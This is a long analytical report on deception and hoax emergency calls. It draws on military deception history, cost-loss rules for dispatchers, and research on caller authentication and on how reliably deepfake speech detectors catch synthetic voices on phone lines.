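Historians broadly agree that the Germans expected a second landing, but they disagree about how much Fortitude contributed to that expectation. Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* concludes that the double agents clearly influenced the decision to wait. It notes that Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports in accounts of his meetings with Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command. Other factors may also explain the wait. German army intelligence was already overcounting Allied divisions, V-1 flying bomb launch sites near Calais needed protection, and Allied bombing had wrecked the bridges that reinforcements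 would have used. Many of the divisions at Calais also lacked the vehicles to move quickly.

The evidence about Rundstedt doesn't establish that he would have acted differently without Garbo, because a commander will readily quote a spy who agrees with him. Fortitude probably had most of its effect after 6 June, by prolonging a mistake that the fighting in Normandy should have corrected.

### Starfish decoy fires

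Britain had earlier used false emergencies to protect its cities. Colonel John Turner already ran a programme of dummy airfields, and he extended it to cities after German bombers devastated Coventry in November 1940. His new sites, known as Starfish, were meant to look from the air like a town on fire. They stood about four miles from the place they protected and at least a mile from any other settlement. By the end of the war, 237 decoys protected 81 towns and cities.

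Night bombers often found a town by the fires that the first aircraft had started. When the first incendiary bombs fell, a crew in a bunker near a decoy site lit fires there, while firefighters in the town tried to put out the real ones. The next aircraft saw a blaze roughly where their navigators expected one, and some of them bombed it.

Estimates suggest that the decoys drew no more than a few per cent of German bombs. The results varied greatly from night to night. In April 1941, decoys on Hayling Island drew most of a raid intended for neighbouring Portsmouth, but on other nights crews ignored the decoys. Crews also missed their targets by miles when no decoy was involved, so some bombs that landed beside a decoy would have fallen in fields anyway. Even a small share could be worthwhile, because a decoy needed only some fuel and a few people in a bunker. If decoys drew 3% of the bombs,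 then 30 of every 1,000 tons aimed at a city fell on open country.

Starfish resembles the hoaxes that emergency services face more than Fortitude does. It had to work for only a few hours, it relied on a single visual cue, and the people it deceived were tired and had no time to check. It also imitated a fire, as the picture of the burning truck in Manila did.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

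Egypt's deception in 1973 was mainly about whether and when it would attack. Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula in 1967 and held the bank of the Suez Canal with a small force. Its defence depended on calling up reservists, and it counted on about 48 hours' warning to do so.

Egyptian troops repeatedly exercised along the canal, which made military activity there seem normal. According to *Deception Through Perception* (Edmondson, 2020), a study by a US Army officer, the exercises also let Egypt see how long Israel took to respond and where it sent its forces.

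In May 1973 Israel called up some reservists in response to signs of war, at considerable cost, but no attack came. This strengthened the position of Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, who had said that war was unlikely. When Egypt announced another exercise for early October, it provided an innocent explanation for the troop movements. On 6 October about 32,000 Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal, where fewer than 600 Israelis were manning the forts.

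The exercises were only part of the reason Israel was surprised. Israeli intelligence firmly believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, so Zeira might have explained away the build-up even without the earlier false alarms. Some Israeli generals did recognise that Egypt and Syria were mobilising, and an armoured brigade that the army had moved to the Golan Heights helped stop the Syrians there. Surprise gave Egypt a strong start, but Israeli forces recovered and crossed the canal before the ceasefire.

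Davis and Grabo had described a similar failure a year before the Egyptian attack. In the summer of 1968, the Soviet Union announced military exercises in Eastern Europe to cover its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts accepted the announcements because every earlier one had been accurate, and even after the invasion some still wrote about the exercises as real events. Israel, by contrast, had become less alert after an alarm that came to nothing.

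### Principles from military deception

*Joint Publication 3-13.4* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, sets out principles for military deception, which it defines as deliberately misleading enemy decision-makers so that they take, or fail to take, particular actions. Planners ask three questions, summed up as "see, think, do": whether the target will see the deception, whether he will think it is genuine, and what he will do as a result.

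The first of the manual's eleven maxims is Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to reinforce a belief someone already has than to change it. Fortitude did this with the German belief that the Allies would land at Calais. The Germans also used the principle later in 1944, when they code-named their winter offensive in the Ardennes "Watch on the Rhine". The name suggested a defensive operation, which American forces expected.

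In 1943, a year before D-Day, the Allies pretended to be about to land near Boulogne, hoping to draw the German air force into battle. The Germans hardly reacted, because an invasion of France that year was obviously unlikely.

The manual also warns that deception usually gets harder as the target gains more sources to check the facts against, but that the deceiver is more likely to be believed when he controls more of those sources. This explains why the double agents mattered so much. British intelligence controlled the German spies in Britain, and Germany could rarely check from the air. The spies' reports agreed with the fake radio traffic, and the two seemed independent even though the same planners were behind both.

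A third maxim is to plan for feedback. Allied codebreakers could read German messages, so the planners knew which parts of the story the Germans had accepted and could adjust the rest. Otherwise, they would have sent out reports for months without knowing whether the Germans believed them.

A target can believe a deception and still not act as the deceiver wants. The manual gives the example of an American unit of 1,100 men that staged 21 deceptions in 1944 and 1945. In one, the unit faked a build-up of tanks opposite a weakened German division. Both the division and the German army commander believed it was real, but the commander attacked at once because he thought the tanks were about to overrun him. The Americans had wanted him to stay put. For this reason, the manual advises planners to define success by what the target does.

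Edmondson argues that deception works best when it targets the person with the authority to move the forces, such as Hitler in 1944 or Israeli prime minister Golda Meir in 1973. This is plausible, since persuading a junior officer achieves nothing if he can't give the order. But both of his main cases were deceptions that succeeded, so they can't establish that deceptions aimed at lower levels fail more often.

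### How often deception works

Whaley studied 168 battles in 17 wars between 1914 and 1968, and the introduction to Davis and Grabo's paper summarises his results. Of 50 battles in which the attacker achieved intense surprise, the attacker was defeated in one and far exceeded its goals in 17. Of 50 fought without initial surprise, the attacker was defeated in 30 and substantially exceeded expectations in only one.

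Whaley also found that deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of strategic surprises and 57% of tactical ones. Secrecy alone explained very few. He concluded that planning a deception made surprise eight times more likely.

These figures overstate what deception can do. Attackers who have the time and staff to plan an elaborate deception probably also have better intelligence and more troops, which would help them win even without the deception. The 82% is the share of surprises that involved deception, not the share of deceptions that worked.

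The number of failed deceptions is unknown because failures are harder to find. If an enemy doesn't notice a false radio signal, his files contain nothing about it, and the planners have little reason to publicise it. Suppose historians know of 50 deceptions, of which 40 worked, a success rate of 80%. If another 50 failed without leaving a trace, the true rate is 40%. The same problem affects the eight bank and jewellery robberies described earlier, because a diversion that drew no police response would not look like one.

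Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* examined a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of operations, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80%. Random sampling avoids choosing battles because they make good stories, but the sample is small, and both successful and failed deceptions may be missing from thin records.

The 2006 edition of US doctrine on deception, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the ways a deception can fail: the target may not receive the story, not believe it, be unable to act, hesitate, act in unforeseen ways or discover the deception.

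### Threats and sightings linked to states

States can put pressure on another country's police and security forces without going to war. Officials have blamed Russia for several recent cases, though the amount of evidence varies widely. None of the cases below is known to have involved synthetic media.

On 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, emailed bomb threats reached polling places in several states. Police found no bombs. In Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, the threats briefly closed a few polling places, and some stayed open late to make up the time. The FBI said many of the threats appeared to come from Russian email domains. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's chief election official, blamed Russia directly, and the Russian embassy denied it.

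The FBI had good reason to word this carefully. A Russian email domain shows which service handled a message, but not who sent it or whether a government ordered it, and people outside Russia can use such services too. Russian involvement is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weak. The most likely aim was to frighten voters or discredit the election, which would make the police searches a side effect.

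Schools and kindergartens in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania received hundreds of emailed bomb threats in October 2023. Some evacuated, and police found no explosives. In countries this small, simultaneous searches can require the same officers. Officials in the region suspected a Russian campaign. Similar messages reached three neighbouring countries at about the same time, which suggests coordination, but one person with a mailing list could also have sent them, and the governments published little evidence tying the emails to a Russian agency.

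The first question about the drone sightings at European airports in autumn 2025 is whether there were any drones. Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for almost four hours on the evening of 22 September after reports of large drones nearby, and Oslo's airport also closed for a time that night. Munich's airport suspended flights on two consecutive evenings in early October. Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, said she could not rule out Russian involvement, which Russia denied. In the weeks that followed, Danish authorities did not name an operator or display a captured drone from Copenhagen.

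Drones are hard to identify at night, and people who have heard about a sighting are more likely to mistake an aeroplane or a bright star for a drone. Some of the autumn's reports may have been accurate and others were probably honest mistakes, but it is difficult to tell them apart afterwards. Closing a runway is a reasonable precaution in either case. The sightings also took up scarce equipment and staff, since several countries lent Denmark counter-drone teams before two European summits in Copenhagen at the start of October.

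The evidence in Poland's case, two weeks before Copenhagen's, was much firmer. About 20 drones crossed into Polish airspace during a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down, and searchers collected the wreckage. Whether Russia sent them into Poland deliberately remained in dispute, but the drones were undoubtedly real and Russian.

### Synthetic media in the wars since 2022

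Public accounts of the wars from 2022 to 2026 contain no clear case in which synthetic media made an army send troops to the wrong place. Most of the known fakes were propaganda, meant to change what soldiers or civilians thought about the war.

In March 2022 hackers put a fabricated video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news website. In it he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, and Zelensky quickly dismissed it in one of his own. In November 2023 fake videos showed Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's top general, calling for a revolt against Zelensky. Fabricated scenes of destruction circulated widely during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, but such images affect opinion more than they affect where units go.

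The nearest thing to a diversion was a broadcast in June 2023, when hackers got a fake address by Vladimir Putin onto radio and television in Russian regions near Ukraine. The voice announced that Ukrainian troops had crossed the border, declared martial law and told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia. A mass evacuation would have blocked roads and occupied police. The Kremlin said the broadcast was a hack, and there were no credible reports of a mass evacuation or of troops moving because of it. Whoever made it may only have wanted to cause panic.

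Physical decoys have a better record on the battlefield than synthetic media. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russia has sent cheap decoy drones alongside armed ones so that Ukrainian air defences waste missiles and attention on harmless targets. Physical decoys work by appearing on radar or drone cameras, whereas a generated image can mislead commanders only if someone gets it into the reports they read.

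Successful uses may also be secret. The Allies kept parts of Fortitude secret for decades, and an army that moved a brigade because of a synthetic voice would probably not announce it. The absence of public cases is therefore weaker evidence about battlefield deception than about propaganda, which its makers want people to see.

### What carries over to a city's dispatchers

Magruder's principle applies most clearly to fakes that the public shares. The pictures of the Lancaster bridge and the Daejeon wolf fitted what people already expected. The principle matters less for a direct call about a gunman, because a hoaxer only has to leave the dispatcher in doubt, while an army has to persuade an enemy general.

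Dispatchers can usefully borrow the military habit of judging a deception by what units do in response. If one dispatcher believes a call and another strongly suspects a hoax, but both send the same number of cars, they leave the town equally exposed. Suspicion only helps if it changes how the rest of the town is covered.

Agreement between sources can mislead a control room as it misled the Germans. British planners had to work for years to gain control of the channels, but in a city, honest people and agencies can all pass on the same fabrication, as they did with the Daejeon wolf. US doctrine would call each of them a conduit, a route by which information reaches the decision-maker. Dispatchers who count reports need to ask whether any of the callers saw the event.

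A city can check a reported emergency directly. A real fire in a tower block is visible from hundreds of windows, and a fire crew can drive past. The Germans could not do the equivalent in Kent in 1944, which is partly why British deception worked. Direct checking is hardest when the reported emergency is inside a closed building such as a school.

Feedback matters much less to a hoaxer than it did to the planners of Fortitude, who had to maintain a story for months and adjust it as German opinion shifted. A false emergency call has already diverted resources once the responders leave.

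The cry-wolf effect is a civilian counterpart to Egypt's repeated exercises, although hoaxers can produce it without planning to. Military responses to suspected deception transfer poorly to emergency dispatch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders they can ignore a deception, expose it, exploit it or defeat it. A commander who ignores a suspected enemy feint accepts a risk to his own forces, but when a dispatcher ignores a suspected hoax, the risk falls on the caller, a member of the public who in most kinds of emergency call is telling the truth.

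## How dispatchers should act on a doubtful report

Dispatchers who suspect a hoax rarely have proof, so they must risk either sending units to an emergency that doesn't exist or withholding them from a real one.

Economists call this a cost-loss problem. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) gives the rule, which is to accept a risk only while its probability is below the cost of avoiding it divided by the loss it threatens. Let C be the cost of a wasted full response, mostly harm to other people who wait longer, and let B be the harm that a response to a real event prevents. If the report has probability p of being real, sending units prevents p × B of harm on average and costs C, so dispatchers should send them whenever p is greater than C/B.

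Suppose B is 200 times C, so that responding is worthwhile when a report has more than a 1/200, or 0.5%, chance of being real. If 900 of 1,000 reports are hoaxes, a base rate of 90%, responding to all of them uses 1,000C, and the 100 real ones return 20,000C. Five real reports would be enough to break even. The ratio doesn't have to be as high as 200, because at this base rate a full response is right as long as B is more than ten times C.

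Reports of school attacks come much closer to the threshold. Based on the earlier figures of four real school attacks in a year and about 850 school hoaxes, the chance that a report is real is about 0.47%, just under the threshold in the example. The true chance is higher because the FBI's count is narrow, and B is probably far more than 200C when children's lives are at stake. If the ratio were 500, the threshold would be 0.2%. A full response would still be right, but the chance would exceed the threshold by a factor of about two instead of twenty. If AI callers then tripled the number of hoaxes while real attacks stayed at four, the chance would fall to 0.16%, and the rule would no longer justify a full response to a single uncorroborated call.

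### The last cars cost the most

So far C has been a fixed number, but it grows as fewer cars are left to cover other calls. The table shows how long everyone else waits as more cars leave for the school. It uses the same Erlang C formula as before and the same town, with ten patrol cars, four of them busy on average.

| Cars sent to the school | Cars left | Chance that all are busy | Mean wait for a car |
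|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.9% | 3 seconds |
| 1 | 9 | 2.4% | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 8 | 6% | 27 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 14% | 81 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 28% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 55% | 17 minutes |

The first car adds about six seconds to the mean wait, and the fifth adds more than 12 minutes, about three quarters of the total. These long-run averages overstate the effect of an hour's search, but the fifth car still adds far more delay than the first.

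The dispatcher should therefore apply the rule to each car, not just to the whole response. At a base rate of 90%, and with B still at 200C, the fifth car is worth sending only if it adds at least about 4% of the whole response's benefit. It might, if the building is large and someone inside is shooting. But if the chance that the report is real is 1%, the fifth car has to add about 37% of the benefit, which is hard to believe when four cars are already there.

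A wasted response does more harm when the hoax is a deliberate diversion, because a second emergency is planned to coincide with it. But very few hoaxes seem to be diversions, so they add little to the average harm. If one hoax in 1,000 covers another crime, and the absence of police makes that crime worse by 100C, the average harm from a hoax rises by a tenth and the threshold goes from 0.5% to 0.55%. The possibility of a diversion is therefore a good reason to keep a car in reserve, but a poor reason to ignore the call.

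### What a quick check is worth

Dispatchers can also check a report before sending units or while the units are on their way. Suppose a check takes a minute, each minute of delay loses 10% of B, or 20C, and turning the cars round after a minute saves half of C. If the chance that the report is real is 10%, holding the cars during the check loses an average of 2C in benefit and saves only 0.45C, so the dispatcher should send them and check on the way. Holding them is better only when the chance is below about 2.4%.

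A man called a suicide hotline, claimed that he had shot his girlfriend at Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene's home in Georgia, and said he would kill himself next. Hotline staff recognised the address and transferred the call. Police in Rome, Georgia, contacted Greene's private security team, learned that she was safe and cancelled the response while officers were still on their way, according to Amy (2023), in *Lawmakers are fed up with 'swatting' calls reporting fake shootings*. Most households have no security team, but dispatchers can check a report about a school or hotel in the same way by calling the school office or reception desk.

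The check has to be reliable, because a wrong all-clear loses all of B. In the example, cancelling is worthwhile only if the check wrongly clears fewer than about one in 44 real emergencies. A school secretary's report that the corridor outside her door is quiet may not meet that standard in a building with 2,000 students. The dispatcher could then cut the response to two cars instead of cancelling it.

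A quick check is also worth making on reports that fall below the threshold for a full response. If the chance that a report is real is 0.1%, a full response isn't worthwhile. A one-minute phone call, which would still save 90% of B if the emergency were real, is worth 0.18C on average and probably takes far fewer resources than that. When dispatchers can make such checks, they have almost no reason to dismiss a report outright.

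Experiments suggest that people use checks when they have them. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty products. When only 10% of alarms were true and the students couldn't check them, they acted on about 16%. A second group, who could check each alarm in about eight seconds, checked nearly all of them, even when the alarms were usually false, and almost nobody ignored alarms.

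Checking alarms took students' time away from their other work. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check them completed about 19% fewer orders for supplies than students who could not. A call-taker with a queue faces the same trade-off, and Manzey and colleagues found that extra workload changed how people responded to alarms. Call-takers are most likely to skip checks when many calls come in at once.

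### Where the rule can go wrong

Nobody knows B or C precisely. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, estimated that a swatting incident can cost taxpayers thousands of dollars, Amy reported. If C is $5,000, then 200C is $1 million. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so using a ratio of 200 means assuming that police save one life in about every ten real incidents. That is plausible for a gunman in a crowded building but too high for many other calls. B also counts only the harm that officers can still prevent. Many attacks are over before the police arrive, and a fast response can then save only the wounded.

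The armed response can also kill someone, as it did Andrew Finch, 28, in Wichita, Kansas, on 28 December 2017. According to Colorado Lawyer's *Finch v. Rapp* (2022), a caller told the authorities that he had shot his father and was holding his mother and brother at gunpoint, and he threatened to set the house on fire and kill himself. Officers surrounded the address he gave. Finch, who had no idea why they were there, was killed after he opened his front door and stepped onto the porch.

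Several officers shouted different commands at Finch. About ten seconds later Officer Justin Rapp, who thought he saw Finch reach for a gun, fired one rifle shot into his chest. Finch was unarmed and died within minutes. Rapp was the only one of nearly a dozen officers present to fire, according to Techdirt's *Kansas Police Officer Who Killed Innocent Man During A Swatting*. An internal police investigation cleared him. In 2022 a federal appeals court let the family's claim against Rapp go ahead because a jury could reasonably find that Finch was unarmed and unthreatening, but it rejected the claim against the city. Justia's *Finch, et al. v. Rapp* (2022) summarises the ruling. In 2023 the city agreed to pay $5 million, which went to Finch's two children.

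Such deaths raise the threshold only slightly on average. If police kill one person in every 10,000 swattings, and a death is valued at $10 million, deaths add $1,000 to the average cost of a false report. C then rises from $5,000 to $6,000, and the threshold from 0.5% to 0.6%. The one in 10,000 is a guess, because nobody keeps a reliable count of swattings or of the deaths they cause. If the true rate were ten times higher, the threshold would still be only 1.5%.

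The calculation shouldn't reassure anyone much, because the response endangers a person who didn't make the call and doesn't benefit. But that danger depends mostly on what officers do when they arrive. A dispatcher who doubts a report can still send cars quickly and tell the officers that it rests on one unconfirmed call, so they know the person who opens the door may be a victim.

Hoaxers can exploit the rule too. The Wichita caller described a killing, two hostages, a fire and a suicide, each of which raises B. A caller can halve the threshold by adding one sentence that doubles the number of people supposedly in danger. A rule based only on the severity of the reported event can therefore send the most officers to the most exaggerated hoax. Dispatchers can limit this by not treating further alarming details from the same caller as extra evidence. Information the caller doesn't control,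 such as a second call from another part of the building, should raise their estimate that the report is true.

The rule also ignores the effect of a response on later reports. Torswats' customers paid for a visible police response, so every full response advertises the service, and C should include that effect. The effect is hard to quantify, and a city that stopped responding to discourage hoaxers would also abandon real callers.

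### Whether false alarms wear people down

Dispatchers might also gradually stop following the rule after seeing too many hoaxes. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published the best-known experiments on this cry-wolf effect in 1984. He told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, cancelled the shock and then threatened them again. Judging by their heart rate and skin response, the volunteers were less afraid after a false alarm. The effect was stronger when the new threat resembled the cancelled one, and explaining the cancellation afterwards didn't restore the threat's credibility.

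These volunteers were afraid for themselves, whereas dispatchers have to judge danger to other people. People's fear may also not predict what they do. In further experiments, Breznitz let people take protective action at any point during three successive warnings, and most of those who acted did so as soon as the first one began.

The evidence from real disasters is less consistent. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues put the increase Simmons and Sutter found at 29% to 40% in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). This evidence is indirect, because casualty figures don't record who ignored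 a warning.

Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a warning in their area about how they had responded. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution. But most respondents didn't realize how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at one or two out of ten, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. People are unlikely to have lost trust in warnings because of false alarms they hadn't noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. The researchers urge caution about this finding.

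*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people protected themselves, and people who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to act. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no cry-wolf effect either. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that people usually keep responding if officials explain a false alarm, but that warnings about hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time.

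Carnation, a small town in Washington state, has had repeated false sirens warning that a dam had failed. One resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Another had driven to the evacuation site every time. Their different responses to the same sirens may partly explain why countywide surveys disagree.

Emergency staff differ from all of these people because they handle far more alarms than a householder and work under written rules, such as "send them out", that are meant to override their private doubts. The students in the chemical plant may be the closest comparison. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. But the students lost two points for either a missed fault or a false alarm, so ignoring most alarms was often the best way to score. A dispatcher for whom a missed emergency is 200 times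 as bad as a false alarm has a strong reason to behave differently.

What the control room tells its officers may also matter. Bolton and Katok had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Some got advice on what to do, some got the probability of the loss, and some got both. Advice alone was worse at persuading people to depart from their usual choice, because they trusted it less once it had turned out wrong. Giving both worked nearly as well as whichever worked better alone in each situation. A dispatcher could similarly say "one caller, nothing confirmed, go now" instead of "active shooter". An officer who has heard "active shooter" five times and found five calm schools has more reason to doubt it the sixth time.

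Forecasters have responded to false alarms by raising their threshold for tornado warnings. They now issue fewer false warnings but miss more storms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This can make sense even on the cost-loss rule. In Roulston and Smith's model (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, 2004), fewer people comply as false alarms rise, so warning less often can protect more people. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) applies similar reasoning to building evacuations caused by drills and false bomb threats. The argument is stronger for lockdown alerts than for dispatch, because police cars go where the dispatcher sends them, while students and parents decide for themselves whether to take an alert seriously.

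### Burglar alarms

Some police departments no longer respond to burglar alarms on the strength of the alarm alone. Guidance for the US Justice Department estimated that 94% to 98% of American burglar-alarm calls are false, mostly because of user error and faulty equipment. Officers responded anyway for decades, but Las Vegas ended the practice in 1991 and Salt Lake City did the same in December 2000. Under these rules, known as verified response, someone such as a private guard must confirm signs of a break-in before police attend. Police still respond immediately to panic and hold-up alarms. The number of alarm calls that Salt Lake City police attended fell by about 90%.

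This was reasonable under the C/B rule. Burglars have usually left before the police arrive, so B is small. If B is ten times C, the threshold is 10%, and an alarm with a 4% chance of being real is well below that. If a guard finds a broken window, the chance rises far above the threshold. For a report of a gunman, where B is 200 times C, the threshold is 0.5%, and a 4% chance is eight times that. Cities that refuse to attend unverified burglar alarms but still send everyone to an unverified shooting are therefore being consistent.

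Alarm companies objected that the delay would help burglars. Verified response also makes alarm owners do the checking, and anyone who can't afford a guard gets less protection. A similar rule for emergency calls would leave the checking to people in danger.

### Wasted responses or disbelief

At least for reports of violence, synthetic media are more likely to make dispatchers send units to a hoax than dismiss a real emergency. Fabricated voices and pictures have already sent units to schools, homes and a supposed lorry fire, and none of the cases above involves a real emergency that staff dismissed as AI-made. Staff who follow the dispatch rules will keep sending cars until hoaxes outnumber real reports by hundreds to one, and a few kinds of report, such as lone calls about school gunmen, may be approaching that ratio.

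Disbelief could still do more total harm than wasted responses. If synthetic media caused 300 wasted responses and led staff to dismiss two real emergencies, the wasted responses would do 300C of harm and the two dismissals 400C. The harm from dismissals would also be harder to measure, since a disbelieved caller who survives may never learn why nobody came. Israel's costly false alarm in May 1973 did its damage that October, when it made leaders slower to believe warnings of a real attack.

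Dispatchers are most likely to disbelieve people whose reports carry a lower B or whose manner resembles a fake. Sending a parent a fake photograph of a stranger in the kitchen is now a familiar prank, so a parent who reports one may have to wait while someone checks. Callers who use a speech-generating device are also at risk of being disbelieved, since a detector that correctly labels their voices as synthetic would count against them.

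## Detecting fabricated reports and checking them

A check that wrongly labels a real caller as fake can lead to a death, so the value of each defence depends on how many real callers it mislabels as well as how many fakes it catches.

### The phone line

Call-takers first see a phone number, which hoaxers often fake. American phone companies counter this with a signing scheme called STIR/SHAKEN, which *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, describes. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature that covers the number and a rating of A, B or C. A means the company knows the customer and knows they have a right to the number. B means it knows the customer but not whether they have a right to the number, and C means it can vouch for neither. The receiving company checks the signature with a public key, and the check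 fails if anyone has changed the number on the way.

Only internet-based networks can carry the signature, so a call loses it when crossing parts of the American phone system that still run on older switching equipment. According to TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, the share of calls arriving signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, a drop the company blamed partly on the older equipment. The share has since recovered to 54.8%, the highest on record, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TNS (2026), another vendor, found that 85% of calls between the largest American carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. The FCC has proposed requiring companies to authenticate calls on their older networks too, but the rule was still pending in May 2026.

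On a Next Generation 911 system, the caller's phone company signs the call, a server on the emergency network checks the signature, and the result can appear on the call-taker's screen (Kowdley, Straub and Fox, *Using STIR/SHAKEN to Prevent SWATTING*, 2025). By May 2026, 911 authorities had asked phone companies to deliver calls to nearly 1,700 centres in the necessary format. For older centres, NENA has set out two ways to send the result through the data feed that already gives the caller's location.

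A valid signature is evidence about the caller's number, not about whether the report is true. The Public Safety Threat Alliance says Purgatory made its university calls from Google Voice numbers, which people who sign up for them have a right to use. Some phone companies also give high ratings freely. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls (automated bulk calls) among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

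A missing signature is even weaker evidence, since nearly half of ordinary calls don't have one. A poor rating can penalise legitimate callers. Convo, which relays phone calls for deaf people who use sign language, told the FCC that its carrier planned to rate its users' calls C. Phones without a service contract can dial 911 in the United States but have no working number to sign. For good reason, phone companies may not block a 911 call unless they are certain it is unlawful, and the FCC's plan to block unsigned internet calls exempts emergency lines.

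Caller ID authentication would probably do more good on relatives' phones than on emergency lines. In the fake kidnappings in Lawrence and Boone County, the victim's phone showed a family member's number. If the phone had marked that number as unverified, the family might have hung up and not called the police.

### The voice

Most current speech detectors have two parts. A large model that has learned the general patterns of speech turns a clip into a long list of numbers. A smaller classifier, trained on clips labelled real or synthetic, turns that list into a score. The operator chooses the score above which the detector flags a clip, and a lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speakers. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the share of fakes missed at the cut-off where the detector wrongly flags the same share of genuine clips. Random guessing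 gives an equal error rate of 50%.

Phone lines make synthetic speech harder to detect because they cut off high frequencies, which contain some of its clearest traces. The detector in *SONAR* (2025) had an equal error rate of about 6% on audio sampled 16,000 times a second, but the error rate climbed towards 50% as the researchers reduced the sampling to 4,000 times a second. Traditional phone lines sample audio 8,000 times a second.

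Calling apps also make synthetic speech harder to detect, because they suppress noise and compress speech. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) built *RTCFake*, a collection of about 600 hours of real and synthetic speech, by playing recordings through seven apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original files had an equal error rate of 5.4% on similar files, but 13.8% after the speech had gone through the apps. Detectors trained on eight public collections had error rates between 34% and 49% on the transmitted speech, so the worst were hardly better than chance. Training on matched recordings from before and after transmission lowered the rate on transmitted speech to 6.8%. Developers can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, at least if they have recordings from the right kind of line. The experiment did not test emergency phone lines.

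Detectors also struggle with unfamiliar material. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) calls voice systems that a detector was not trained on a fundamental problem, and notes that every detector flags some genuine speech as fake. In *AUDDT* (2025), a standard detector handled phone distortion fairly well but did little better than guessing on one collection of speech from outside the studio. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that performance dropped sharply when speech passed through neural codecs, which use AI to compress and rebuild sound. Detectors that had learned to treat traces of this compression as a sign of fakery were the worst affected, so they could wrongly flag genuine callers whose phones use it. Emotional speech is also difficult. According to *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection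 Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2026), software that adds feeling to a voice closely imitates natural expression, and call-takers regularly deal with frightened people. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* that deliberately altered audio could get past the freely available detectors of the time.

Speech detectors are also poor at judging whether background noise is fake. The detector tested in *AUDDT* averaged 71% accuracy on faked speech and 52% on faked sounds. Even a perfect detector might have missed the gunfire in the Purgatory calls, because a recording of a real gun isn't synthetic.

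People are worse than the better machine detectors at telling fake voices from real ones. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged fake clips from 138 voice systems, mixed with real recordings. Participants recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a similar study from 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%. A machine detector got 94.5% of all clips right. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of genuine speech. That is plausible, but two of the three collections of real recordings came out after the 2021 study, so the new clips may have been harder to judge.

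Practice raised accuracy slightly, from 67% in the players' first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. But the game told players the right answer every time, while call-takers often never find out whether a call was real. Most listening tests also use short clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out, so they may understate how well call-takers do.

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested two practising forensic voice examiners and found that synthetic speech could pass as the imitated person's even when the examiners explicitly considered that it might be fake. The researchers would use a detector's score in a forensic opinion only if the detector had been validated in conditions like those of the case. By that standard, an emergency centre would have to test a detector on recordings of its own calls before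 relying on it.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an emergency centre takes 100,000 calls, of which 100 have a synthetic voice. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine voices. It therefore flags 95 synthetic calls and 1,998 genuine ones, so only about 4.5% of the flagged calls are synthetic. A call-taker who hung up on every flagged call would hang up on about 21 genuine callers for each synthetic one.

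The assumed error rates are also optimistic. At the 13.8% error rate that Xue and colleagues measured after transmission, the detector would catch 86 fakes and flag almost 13,800 genuine callers, so about 0.6% of the callers it flagged would be fake.

A flag is still a useful prompt to ring the site. In the first example, a one-minute check on each of the 2,093 flagged calls would take about 35 hours of staff time per 100,000 calls, which a large centre could manage.

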